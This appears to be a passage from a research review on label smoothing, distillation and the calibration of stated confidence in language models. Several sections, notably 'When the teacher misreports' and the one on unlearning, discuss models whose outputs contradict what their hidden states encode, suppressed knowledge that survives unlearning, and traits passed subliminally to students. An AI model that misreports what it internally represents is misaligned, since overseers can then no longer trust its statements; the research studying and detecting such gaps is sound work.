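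Guo, Ross and colleagues also analysed a simplified model in which the optimiser can choose the features of every training image freely, subject to a penalty on large weights and features. The best solution has the same symmetrical shape for hard and smoothed labels, but its scale shrinks as the amount of smoothing, ε, increases. At that solution, both losses discard the same detail about individual training images, and smoothing only shrinks the logits. Real networks stop short of the best solution, so some of the extra detail in hard-label networks may remain only because their training is unfinished.

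Collapse damages calibration when it affects misclassified images. Guo, Ross and colleagues tracked the test images that a CIFAR-10 network got wrong. As training continued, the features of these images moved closer to the average of the wrong class, and the network became more confident in its mistakes. Expected calibration error started to rise after epoch 350.

| ECE | Hard labels | Smoothed labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Smoothed labels, then temperature scaling |
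|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| STL-10 | 10.5% | 12.5% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The smoothed networks were worse calibrated after temperature scaling on all three datasets, as in most of the earlier comparisons. Guo, Ross and colleagues attribute this to the tighter clusters. The explanation is plausible, but they did not vary the tightness independently of the labels.

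### Transfer to new tasks

If smoothing removes detail about individual images, the remaining features should be less useful for other tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). They trained 50-layer ResNets on ImageNet, eight networks for each of nine training objectives. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer features for each of eight other datasets. The table shows some of the results.

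| Accuracy | Hard labels | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, the original task | 77.0% | 77.6% |
| Car models | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Food | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Bird species | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Scenes | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 92.0% | 92.9% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy on seven of the eight new datasets. The exception was a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes. The smoothed features were therefore better suited to the classes the network had trained on and less useful for telling other classes apart.

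Other regularisers can also cause this trade-off. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation as 1 minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall. Hard labels gave 0.35 and smoothed labels 0.42. Hard labels with dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, gave 0.46, and hard labels with a stronger penalty on the last layer's weights gave 0.57. The stronger penalty also reduced accuracy at classifying car models further, to 50.3 percent. Tight clusters are therefore not evidence that false labels have distorted a network, because they also form with true labels.

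Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks layer by layer and found consistent differences between training objectives only in the last third of the layers. Fine-tuning the whole network on the new tasks, instead of freezing it, could rebuild what smoothing had removed near the output. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was 86.2 percent for networks first trained on hard labels and 86.3 percent for those trained with smoothing.

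In one experiment, which resembles a probe comparison, they discarded each network's final classifier and trained a new one on the frozen features, using 40,000 ImageNet images that the network had not seen. The new classifier was least accurate on features from networks trained with plain log loss on hard labels, and more accurate where class separation was greater. Smoothing therefore doesn't seem to make the class harder to read from the features. The experiment did not test whether smoothing makes the chance of an error harder to read.

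### The dispute over smoothed teachers

Distillation also tests whether smoothing erases information. If smoothing removes the resemblances between classes that a teacher's outputs normally show, students distilled from a smoothed teacher should perform worse.

Müller and colleagues first found on handwritten digits that label smoothing can improve a teacher but make its student worse. A teacher trained with hard labels and dropout had an error rate of 0.67 percent, and its student 0.74 percent. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59 percent but the student's rose to 0.91 percent. They then distilled a 56-layer ResNet into a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Students of hard-label teachers did best. Students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than small networks trained on smoothed labels without a teacher.

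Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, found instead that students were more accurate when the teacher had trained on smoothed labels. On ImageNet, an 18-layer student of a 50-layer teacher reached 71.4 percent accuracy when the teacher had trained on hard labels and 71.8 percent when it had trained on smoothed ones. A 50-layer student reached 76.3 and 77.1 percent, respectively. They agree that smoothing makes clusters tighter, but argue that it also moves similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, further apart, which helps the student because those classes are the hardest to distinguish.

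These gains don't show that information about resemblances survived, because the student of a smoothed teacher trains on smoothed targets, and smoothing often raises accuracy a little even without a teacher. Shen and colleagues also measured how much a teacher's probabilities vary between images of the same class, and smoothing reduced this variance only from 0.322 to 0.311 in a 50-layer ResNet. But their measure uses squared differences, so differences between small probabilities barely affect it. If a network gives "tench" a probability of one in a thousand for one image of a poodle and one in a million for another, the squared difference is about 0.000001.

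Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the conflict to the distillation temperature. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in percent, of students distilled from a 50-layer ResNet.

| Temperature | 18-layer student, hard-label teacher | 18-layer student, smoothed teacher | 50-layer student, hard-label teacher | 50-layer student, smoothed teacher |
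|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| 64 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

At temperature 1, both students did slightly better with the smoothed teacher, as Shen and colleagues had found. At higher temperatures, the small student did clearly worse with it, but the large one did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues' explanation is that a higher temperature raises the targets for similar classes, which moves the student's poodle clusters back towards each other. The researchers confirmed this movement on the training images of ten classes.

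The number of classes may also contribute. Suppose an ideal teacher trained with ε = 0.1 is certain of the answer. With 1,000 classes, it gives the correct class about 90 percent and every other class 0.01 percent. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the correct class to 9 percent and spreads the other 91 percent over classes mostly unrelated to the picture. With 200 classes, the correct class would keep 18 percent at the same temperature. A large student can match such spread-out targets, but a small one may waste capacity on them. Consistent with this, the small student lost only 0.4 points with a smoothed teacher at temperature 2 on a dataset of 200 bird species, compared with 2.9 points on ImageNet.

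Temperature doesn't settle the whole dispute. Chandrasegaran and colleagues write that Müller and colleagues saw the failure at higher temperatures, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment every smoothed teacher was distilled at temperature 1. The temperature for the hard-label teachers varied and could be chosen to suit the student.

The results make more sense if smoothing preserves more information about which classes look alike than about which individual pictures resemble another class. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged a smoothed teacher's outputs over 1,300 pictures of standard poodles, the other poodle breeds still got more probability than unrelated classes, so the teacher had retained the similarity between the breeds. Müller and colleagues' projections suggest that it lost much of the detail about which individual poodles look most like another breed. That detail also matters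 for honesty, because it helps identify pictures that deserve a less confident answer. However, all three groups judged students by accuracy, not by the quality of their probabilities.

### A teacher's outputs and its hidden states

In ordinary distillation, the teacher affects the loss only through its outputs. Two teachers with the same outputs on the training inputs would produce the same student, even if their hidden states differed. If a teacher's hidden states encode better probabilities than it outputs, the student is still trained on the worse output probabilities.

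Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, tested this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five answer options. They trained a two-layer probe to predict the correct option from the hidden states of all 28 of the teacher's layers. They then trained two DeBERTa students with 86 million parameters each, one on the teacher's output probabilities and the other on the probe's.

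| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's outputs | 44.7% | 74.5% | 29.8 |
| Probe of the teacher's hidden states | 50.3% | 52% | 1.7 |
| Student of the outputs | 26.6% | 48% | 21.4 |
| Student of the probe | 29.4% | 35.5% | 6.1 |

The student trained on the teacher's outputs inherited most of the teacher's overconfidence, while the student trained on the probe's outputs inherited little. Both students also trained on the correct answers, at the same 30 percent weight, so those answers can't explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence that ordinary distillation passes on the probabilities a teacher outputs, even when its hidden states could support better ones.

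This result is weaker evidence about what the teacher "really believed", because the probe learned from correct answers that the teacher never saw, and with 53 million parameters it could have learned part of the task itself. When Brown and Russell fine-tuned the teacher on the training set instead, its accuracy rose to 52.3 percent, so training on the labels can produce a gain of that size by itself. They also tried a probe that uses no labels and searches for a direction in the hidden states that marks exactly one option as true. The student trained with this probe reached 28.5 percent accuracy, but they did not include it in their comparison of confidence.

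Temperature scaling of the teacher is simpler, needs no access to hidden states, and might have worked as well, but Brown and Russell did not compare the probe with it. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is also a crude test, since the two can be equal even if every individual probability is wrong. The probe improved the student's probabilities much more than its accuracy. A student trained only on the correct answers got 29.3 percent of the problems right, almost exactly as many as the student distilled from the probe.

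### Circuits in teachers and students

Students can also produce outputs similar to their teachers' by computing them differently. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2. They gave both models number sequences hidden in short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2", and looked for the components that helped produce the next number. They disabled these components one at a time by replacing their activations with averages from scrambled sequences, and measured how far the correct number's logit fell relative to the previous number's.

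| Function of the attention head | Drop in the teacher | Drop in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moving them to the end of the text | 42% | 73% |
| Finding the next number | 35% | 78% |

An attention head is a component that copies information between positions in a text. The student had equivalents of these three heads but depended on them much more than the teacher did. It had no equivalent of a fourth head, which detected repeated elements, or of a component that pushed the teacher towards the wrong number. A single later component in the student performed the functions of two in the teacher.

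Haskins and Adams found the same dependence on fewer components in a BERT model and its student, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student. On average, disabling a component hurt performance 2.6 to 4 times as much in the students as in their teachers. The two BERT models performed more similarly on the number task than the two GPT-2 models did, but they were less alike in how they computed the answer.

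These comparisons don't isolate the effect of soft targets, because every student was also smaller than its teacher. Haskins and Adams attribute the fragility to the smaller number of parameters, and a model of the student's size trained on hard labels might depend on single components just as much. Haskins and Adams used probes to find where the models represented numbers, but they didn't probe for whether a statement was true or how likely an answer was to be right.

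### Knowledge that a teacher suppresses

The effect of a gap between a model's outputs and its hidden knowledge is clearest when researchers create the gap on purpose. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. A randomly initialised student also learned to match the oracle's outputs.

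All three models now behaved almost identically, but they differed inside. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new student was about as slow as the oracle, which had never seen Korean. Arithmetic experiments, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result. Training the bilingual model to match soft targets almost perfectly had therefore hidden its knowledge without removing it.

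They next used ordinary unlearning methods, which suppress an ability without needing an oracle. One of these trains the model towards a uniform distribution on the unwanted text, which is label smoothing with ε = 1 on that text alone. The model's outputs became uninformative about Korean, but it could still relearn the language quickly. This is an extreme case of a soft target making a model's outputs no longer reflect what its weights contain. Ordinary smoothing is much milder and applies to every example, so it may not have the same effect.

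Lee and colleagues distilled the suppressed models into randomly initialised students, and most of the hidden ability did not transfer. The students relearned it much more slowly than their teachers and, in some cases, almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on the unwanted data. The result was weaker for one unlearning method on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems right and only 62 percent of the other problems.

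The starting weights matter as much as the teacher, because a student that keeps its teacher's weights can also keep the teacher's hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues also made students by partly overwriting the suppressed teacher's weights with random noise before distillation. More noise made the students more resistant to relearning the suppressed knowledge, but restoring their other abilities took more computation.

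A teacher's outputs can also pass a trait to a student even when they seem unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but the effect generally disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models.

### When the teacher misreports

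Suppose a probe of a teacher's hidden states gives a statement a 95 percent chance of being true, while the teacher's output gives it 20 percent. In a student trained on that output, the probe might also give 95 percent while the output gives 20, or both might give 20 percent.

A randomly initialised student with no other evidence about the statement cannot learn the 95 percent, so its hidden states and its output should both settle near 20 percent. In effect, it would believe the falsehood, and a test comparing its outputs with its internal state would show no conflict. Lee and colleagues' new students fit this description, since they seemed to lack the suppressed abilities rather than hide them.

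A student that learned the truth in pretraining is more likely to misreport. Training on the teacher's outputs can change the last steps of its computation and leave its earlier knowledge in place, as happened when the bilingual model learned to match the oracle. Developers who fine-tune a pretrained model on a teacher's outputs could therefore give it the teacher's gap between outputs and knowledge, which a probe might detect.

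The hardest case is a falsehood that conflicts with the teacher's other outputs. A teacher might deny that a drug damages the liver but give accurate probabilities for its trial results, later hospital admissions and its withdrawal from sale. The simplest way to predict all of these outputs may be to represent the damage and learn an exception for the direct question. Even a new student could then encode the truth and misreport it, although no training target stated it. Lee and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about this possibility, because learning English doesn't necessarily enable a model to infer Korean.

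Brown and Russell probed the teacher but not the overconfident student, so their results don't settle the question either. The student's hidden states might contain better probabilities than its output, but it probably encoded little about the answers, since it got only 26.6 percent of the five-option questions right.

None of these studies compares probes for truth or confidence across models trained with hard and soft targets, or checks whether such a probe still works after distillation. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one network, from the same starting weights, on hard labels, smoothed labels and a teacher's outputs. They would then freeze each copy and train the same kind of probe on the same held-out answers to predict when the network is right. If the probes had equal log loss on new questions, the soft targets would have changed the output without removing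 the information about correctness. A higher loss for the smoothed or distilled copies would mean that the information was missing or harder to read. To find out which probability the network uses, they would also have to alter the hidden states that the probe reads and see whether the network's other answers change.

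## Tests of the confidence that models state

When a language model writes "I am 90 percent sure", it generates the 90 like any other word. Log loss trains the model to predict which number comes next in its training text, and that number may have little to do with whether the answer is right. If people on a forum are right only 60 percent of the time when they write "90 percent sure", a model that imitates the forum perfectly will also be right 60 percent of the time when it writes those words. Its token probabilities accurately predict forum text, but its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high.

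*ConfTuner* (2025) points out that the theory of proper losses doesn't apply directly to stated confidence, because the model outputs tokens and not a probability. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time on some kind of question but can't tell which attempts are right. A developer labels its right answers "100%" and its wrong ones "0%". A classifier trained on these labels would settle at 70 percent. A language model would instead learn to write "100%" in 70 percent of cases and "0%" in the rest. If it always chose its most probable token, it would write "100%" every time. ConfTuner avoids this by using a version of the Brier score to score the model's probabilities over a fixed list of confidence tokens. If the true chance of being right is 0.667, the best output is the token for 67 percent.

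No published experiment appears to test whether label smoothing changes stated confidence. Huang and colleagues, for example, measured the probabilities of answer letters instead. In theory the direct effect is small. Smoothing lowers the probability of the token "90" but spreads the difference over the whole vocabulary, so "90" remains by far the most likely number and the stated confidence doesn't shift towards 50. Smoothing could still affect stated confidence indirectly by changing the hidden states from which the model computes the number.

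### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Two papers from 2024 compared models' stated confidence with their token probabilities. *Confidence Under the Hood* used the label "internal overconfidence" for cases such as a confident output distribution paired with the words "very uncertain". *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* found only a weak correlation between the two across individual answers, but a much stronger one after sorting answers into ten bins. The strength also varied by dataset, and one GPT model showed a clear trend on one dataset but almost none on another.

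*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) tested Llama3-70B and Aya23 on machine translation and found little or no correlation between the models' stated confidence and their token probabilities. For one way of asking for confidence, the rank correlation ranged from −0.14 to 0.13, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet the two kinds of measure performed about equally well.

A low correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities doesn't prove that the model misreports its confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result depends on several of the researcher's choices. For example, both scores must describe the model's answer, not the reference answer. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so a model that is certain of the capital of Canada may split its probability between "Ottawa" and "It is Ottawa".

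Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, create the opposite problem. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the model will almost certainly repeat it, right or wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens had an ECE of 36 percent, almost the same as the 37 percent for its stated confidence. But the token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72 percent of the time, while the stated confidence did no better than chance.

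### Stated confidence and hidden states

A probe can detect uncertainty that neither the answer's token probabilities nor the model's stated confidence reveals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the point between its reasoning and its answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. They trained the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on new questions from that dataset and three others.

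| | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 52.9% | 1.4% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 43.6% | 7.8% |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 66.1% | 7.5% |

The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on correctness labels and the stated numbers were produced without them. But labels alone don't explain its advantage. Xi and colleagues also used TriviaQA to fit a curve that converts the stated numbers into calibrated ones. This reduced ECE on TriviaQA to 1.3 percent, but ECE on the other datasets still averaged 27.4 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the probe.

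The probe was better at identifying questions the model could answer than at identifying right answers to a given question. When the model had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 65 percent of the time.

### How a teacher's hidden information makes a student overconfident

In on-policy self-distillation, the student and the teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as the solution. The student has to match the teacher's probabilities without that information.

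Suppose the hidden information favours answer A 70 percent of the time and answer B otherwise, and the teacher correctly gives the favoured answer 99 percent. The student can't tell the two cases apart, so forward KL leads it to average the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL the teacher's log-odds:

forward KL: 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696
reverse KL: 0.7 × ln 99 − 0.3 × ln 99 = 1.84, which is a probability of 0.863

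Answer A is right 69.6 percent of the time, so the student trained with forward KL is calibrated, while the one trained with reverse KL is almost 17 points too confident. This overconfidence grows when the teacher is better informed. If the teacher gives its favoured answer a probability of 99.9 percent, the student trained with reverse KL gives A 94 percent, although A is still right only about 70 percent of the time.

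The same calculation applies to stated confidence. A teacher might compare the student's answer with the solution, then give "1.0" a probability of 99 percent if the answer is right and "0.0" the same probability if it is wrong. A student that is right 70 percent of the time, and can't tell when, would write "1.0" in 70 percent of cases under forward KL and 86 percent under reverse KL. Under forward KL, its average stated confidence would be accurate, but each statement would be 1.0 or 0.0 when the student's chance of being right was 70 percent.

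Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, argue more generally that self-distillation with hidden information produces overconfidence. They prove three propositions.

The first proposition is that a student can't reproduce the teacher's chance of success from the question alone if the information hidden from the student helps to predict correctness. Under squared error, the student's best estimate is its own chance of success. That estimate is calibrated, so the proposition doesn't explain overconfidence.

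The second concerns entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Hidden information lowers the average entropy of the teacher's output by the amount of information it provides about that output. The proof assumes that the model's distribution without the information is the average of its distributions with it, which may not hold for a real language model. Even if it does, the student can be less sharp than its targets. In the example with answers A and B, the teacher's entropy is 0.06, while the student's is 0.61 under forward KL and 0.40 under reverse KL. The artificial sharpening therefore depends on the divergence, and Zhang and colleagues' experiments use reverse KL.

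According to the third proposition, a teacher with helpful information has a higher average chance of success than the student, so copying its confidence makes the student too optimistic. This nearly restates the assumption that the information helps, and it concerns the teacher's success with its own answers. In on-policy distillation, however, the confidence token comes after the student's answer, and a teacher that checked this answer against the solution would give wrong answers low confidence. The proposition can explain overconfidence only if the teacher doesn't make that check.

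### Confidence rises, but accuracy rises faster

Zhang and colleagues tested two self-distillation methods, SDFT and SDPO, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on tasks that require choosing and calling software tools. The teacher's prompt includes a demonstration of a correct response in SDFT and one of the student's own successful attempts in SDPO. The table gives average stated confidence, followed by accuracy, in percent.

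| | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 89.7 / 31.0 | 97.2 / 49.1 | 93.5 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 / 64.7 | 99.6 / 67.6 | 97.3 / 66.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.1 / 33.8 | 88.2 / 45.2 | 94.9 / 63.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 91.1 / 54.4 | 98.1 / 67.6 | 98.5 / 68.0 |

Distillation raised stated confidence in every case, as the theory predicts. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank every time in Zhang and colleagues' figures, although they write that distillation widened it. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, the gap fell from 58.7 points to 48.1 with SDFT and to 12.9 with SDPO. On tools, it hardly changed. The models were extremely overconfident before distillation, which then raised their accuracy more than their confidence.

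High stated confidence doesn't require a teacher with hidden information, which further weakens the case that the teacher causes it. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and uses no teacher, left Qwen3-8B with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9 percent on chemistry, compared with 15.7 percent for SDPO. SDPO had the lower ECE in three of the four combinations of model and task.

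The effect on discrimination was inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model stated strictly higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, counting ties as failures. After SDFT, this rate fell from 39.6 to 8.5 percent for Qwen3-8B on tools, because the model stated the same confidence for nearly every answer. For Olmo on tools, the rate rose from 35.1 to 50.3 percent. SDPO improved it in all four cases.

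The SDFT results may have a simpler explanation than leaked certainty. The demonstration in the teacher's prompt ends with the line "Confidence: 1.0", so the teacher may just copy that number, and the student may learn it from the teacher. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the number from the demonstration and leaving the solution in place.

### Replacing the number with a success rate

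Zhang and colleagues' fix, CaOPD, changes nothing in the distillation except the confidence. For each training question, they sample eight answers from the student and check them. If six are right, they set the confidence stated in both the student's text and the teacher's prompt to 0.75. The number then reflects how often the student succeeds without the hidden information.

| ECE | SDFT | SDFT with repair | SDPO | SDPO with repair |
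|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 48.6% | 26.6% | 15.7% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 32.1% | 22.8% | 29.8% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 42.9% | 17.6% | 28.6% | 24.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 30.4% | 17.7% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

The repair reduced ECE everywhere, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. It also improved discrimination in all eight comparisons. A separate test on Qwen3-8B replaced the checker with agreement between the student's answers and the teacher's. ECE on chemistry was almost the same, at 27.1 percent.

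After SDFT with the repair, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on tools averaged 69.9 percent, close to its accuracy of 70.6 percent. Its ECE was still 22.8 percent, because it was overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others.

With four or fewer samples per question, the student remained overconfident. A single sample gives a measured success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so the student learns to write one of those numbers, even though they average out to the true rate. Eight samples allow intermediate values but are still noisy. If the true success rate is 70 percent, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 16 points.

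Zhang and colleagues say the student learns a general skill of turning its uncertainty into a number, but the results on new tasks offer little support for this. After training on tools with the repair, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 35.8 percent on chemistry, better than the 59.9 percent without it, but it was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training on chemistry with the repair, it stated 95.4 percent confidence on tools and was right 64.7 percent of the time. Its ECE of 30.7 percent was only slightly below the original model's 32.4 percent.

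### Released models

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction-tuned models with models that DeepSeek distilled from R1's text, and with distilled models that were trained further with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter versions on AIME, a mathematics competition, and SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. All three models come from the Qwen2.5 family.

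| | Accuracy, AIME | ECE, AIME | Accuracy, SimpleQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 9.7% | 75.2% | 5.3% | 62.3% |
| Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 70.2% |
| Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 18.3% | 6.8% | 62.4% |

On mathematics, the distilled model was far better calibrated than the instruction-tuned one, but mainly because it solved many more problems. If both models were overconfident at every level of confidence, their average stated confidence would work out to about 85 percent for the instruction-tuned model and 90 percent for the distilled one. On AIME, the distilled model was also better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, doing so 81 percent of the time compared with 70 percent for the instruction-tuned model. On factual questions, where distillation hardly improved accuracy, the distilled model was worse calibrated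 and no better at ranking answers.

The distilled models also declined to answer much less often. Across SimpleQA and a second set of factual questions, the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 questions unanswered, while the distilled one left 76. On the questions that only the distilled model answered, it was right just 3.7 percent of the time, and its ECE was 72 percent.

ECE covers only the questions that a model attempts, which favours models that skip the hardest ones. When Zeng and colleagues considered only questions that all three models had answered, the distilled model's disadvantage shrank to an ECE of 64.0 percent, compared with 59.1 percent for the instruction-tuned model.

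These comparisons can't isolate the effect of distillation because the distilled models started from base models and did not receive the general reinforcement learning that the instruction-tuned models did. Two other distilled models that started from instruction-tuned checkpoints also rarely declined to answer, so the starting point probably isn't the cause. The loss of "I don't know" answers could still come from the teacher's text, the selection of correct solutions or the lack of later training. Training on text also uses hard targets, so these results don't show what training on a teacher's full probabilities would do.

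Zhang and colleagues tested 12 other released models on chemistry and found that not all of them state high confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 99.7 percent on average and was right 71.9 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8 percent, and its ECE was 2.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't eliminate overconfidence, but the more accurate models in their table generally had a lower ECE. They attribute the overconfidence to methods such as on-policy distillation. This explanation is hard to check because developers disclose little about how they trained these models.

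### Expressions of doubt during reasoning

Hidden information can also change how a model reasons before it states a confidence. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, and varied the amount of help it received. They counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt or rechecking, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe".

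| Help in the prompt | Share solved | Response length, in tokens | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final solution, without the reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An earlier response written with the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, with the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the decline comes from shorter responses, but words of doubt also fell per thousand tokens, from 14 without help to about 5 with the full solution. This reduction may suit a model with the solution in its prompt, but not a student that has to solve the problem alone.

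Kim, Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only from 54.8 to 51.0 percent when it had written those responses without help, but to 20.2 percent when it had written them with the full solution. Every response was correct in both cases, so correctness alone doesn't make a response suitable for training. But the two sets also differed greatly in length, and the larger drop may have come more from the model learning to stop early than from it losing expressions of doubt.

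On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also reduced this model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40 percent, while GRPO raised it slightly. In chemistry, SDPO had shortened responses and quickly improved performance. Kim, Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of problems. A model can learn a confident shortcut for a narrow set of tasks, but it needs to detect and correct its mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

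*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment in which models were told to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned on their correct responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent for one model and from 16.7 to 3.3 percent for another. AIME has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to two and four problems.

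Neither paper's accuracy results show whether the models became less honest. A model can write "Wait" to check an answer or to admit doubt, and it could write fewer such words but still state an accurate confidence at the end.

### Training a model to state what a probe reads

Distillation can also make a model's stated confidence more honest if the distillation target is the model's own internal state. Brown and Russell distilled a probe's probabilities into a student classifier. Xi and colleagues trained language models to state the probe's output in words.

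Xi and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each TriviaQA question from the original reasoning model. They replaced any confidence numbers in the reasoning and the final answer with the probe's score for that response. For example, where the model had written "My confidence is around 85%" about a wrong answer that the probe scored at 0.665, they changed the number to 66 percent. Another model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" followed by 35 percent. They then fine-tuned the base version of the original model on the edited text.

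| Qwen3-14B, stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, average of the other three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 17.8% | 54.2% |
| Student of the original numbers | 15.9% | 52.2% |
| Student of measured success rates | 9.3% | 22.7% |
| ConfTuner | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Student of the probe | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Student of the probe's average for each question | 1.2% | 9.9% |

The student trained on unchanged numbers was nearly as overconfident as the original model, so the improvement comes from the new numbers and not from fine-tuning itself. All the students had almost the same accuracy.

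The measured success rates were closer to the model's true accuracy on the training questions than the probe's scores were, yet they produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn the probe's scores because they depend on information in the model's hidden states. A success rate also reflects things that the hidden states don't encode, and the student can only memorise that part. To test this, they trained one student on the success-rate values, reassigned to the training responses in the order of the probe's scores. Its ECE on the other datasets was 14.5 percent, which closed most of the gap to the student trained on the probe's own scores.

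They also compared the students' stated confidence with the probe's readings, on the quarter of TriviaQA responses where the original model's stated confidence exceeded the probe's reading by the most. The student trained on the probe's readings differed from the probe by 16 points on average, and the student trained on the original model's stated confidence differed by 59. This is the clearest evidence that distillation can bring stated confidence closer to what a model represents internally, although the probe's readings came from the hidden states of the original model, not those of the students.

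The probe of hidden states can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and a student trained on the probe learns to do the same. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues looked at questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. The probe gave those answers an average confidence of 67 percent, and the student's confidence was also high. The method also needs access to hidden states during training. On mathematics problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

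ConfTuner was slightly worse calibrated than the probe's student, but ranked answers better on the other datasets. It trains only the final confidence number, which can then contradict the reasoning. When responses also stated a confidence during reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28 percent of cases for ConfTuner and 0.1 percent for the probe's student.

### Rewarding accurate numbers

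Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating an accurate number, without a teacher. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, combines correctness with the Brier score. If the model states confidence q, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
−q² for a wrong answer

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². This maximum rises with p, so the reward gives the model no incentive to choose a less reliable answer.

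Although log loss is strictly proper, combining it with a reward for correctness can favor wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus the log loss on the stated confidence. A model that has a 50 percent chance of being right and reports it honestly would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. If it instead gave an answer that is certainly wrong and stated 0 percent confidence, it would earn 0. Log loss gives the right incentive when the model can't affect the outcome, but here the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence.

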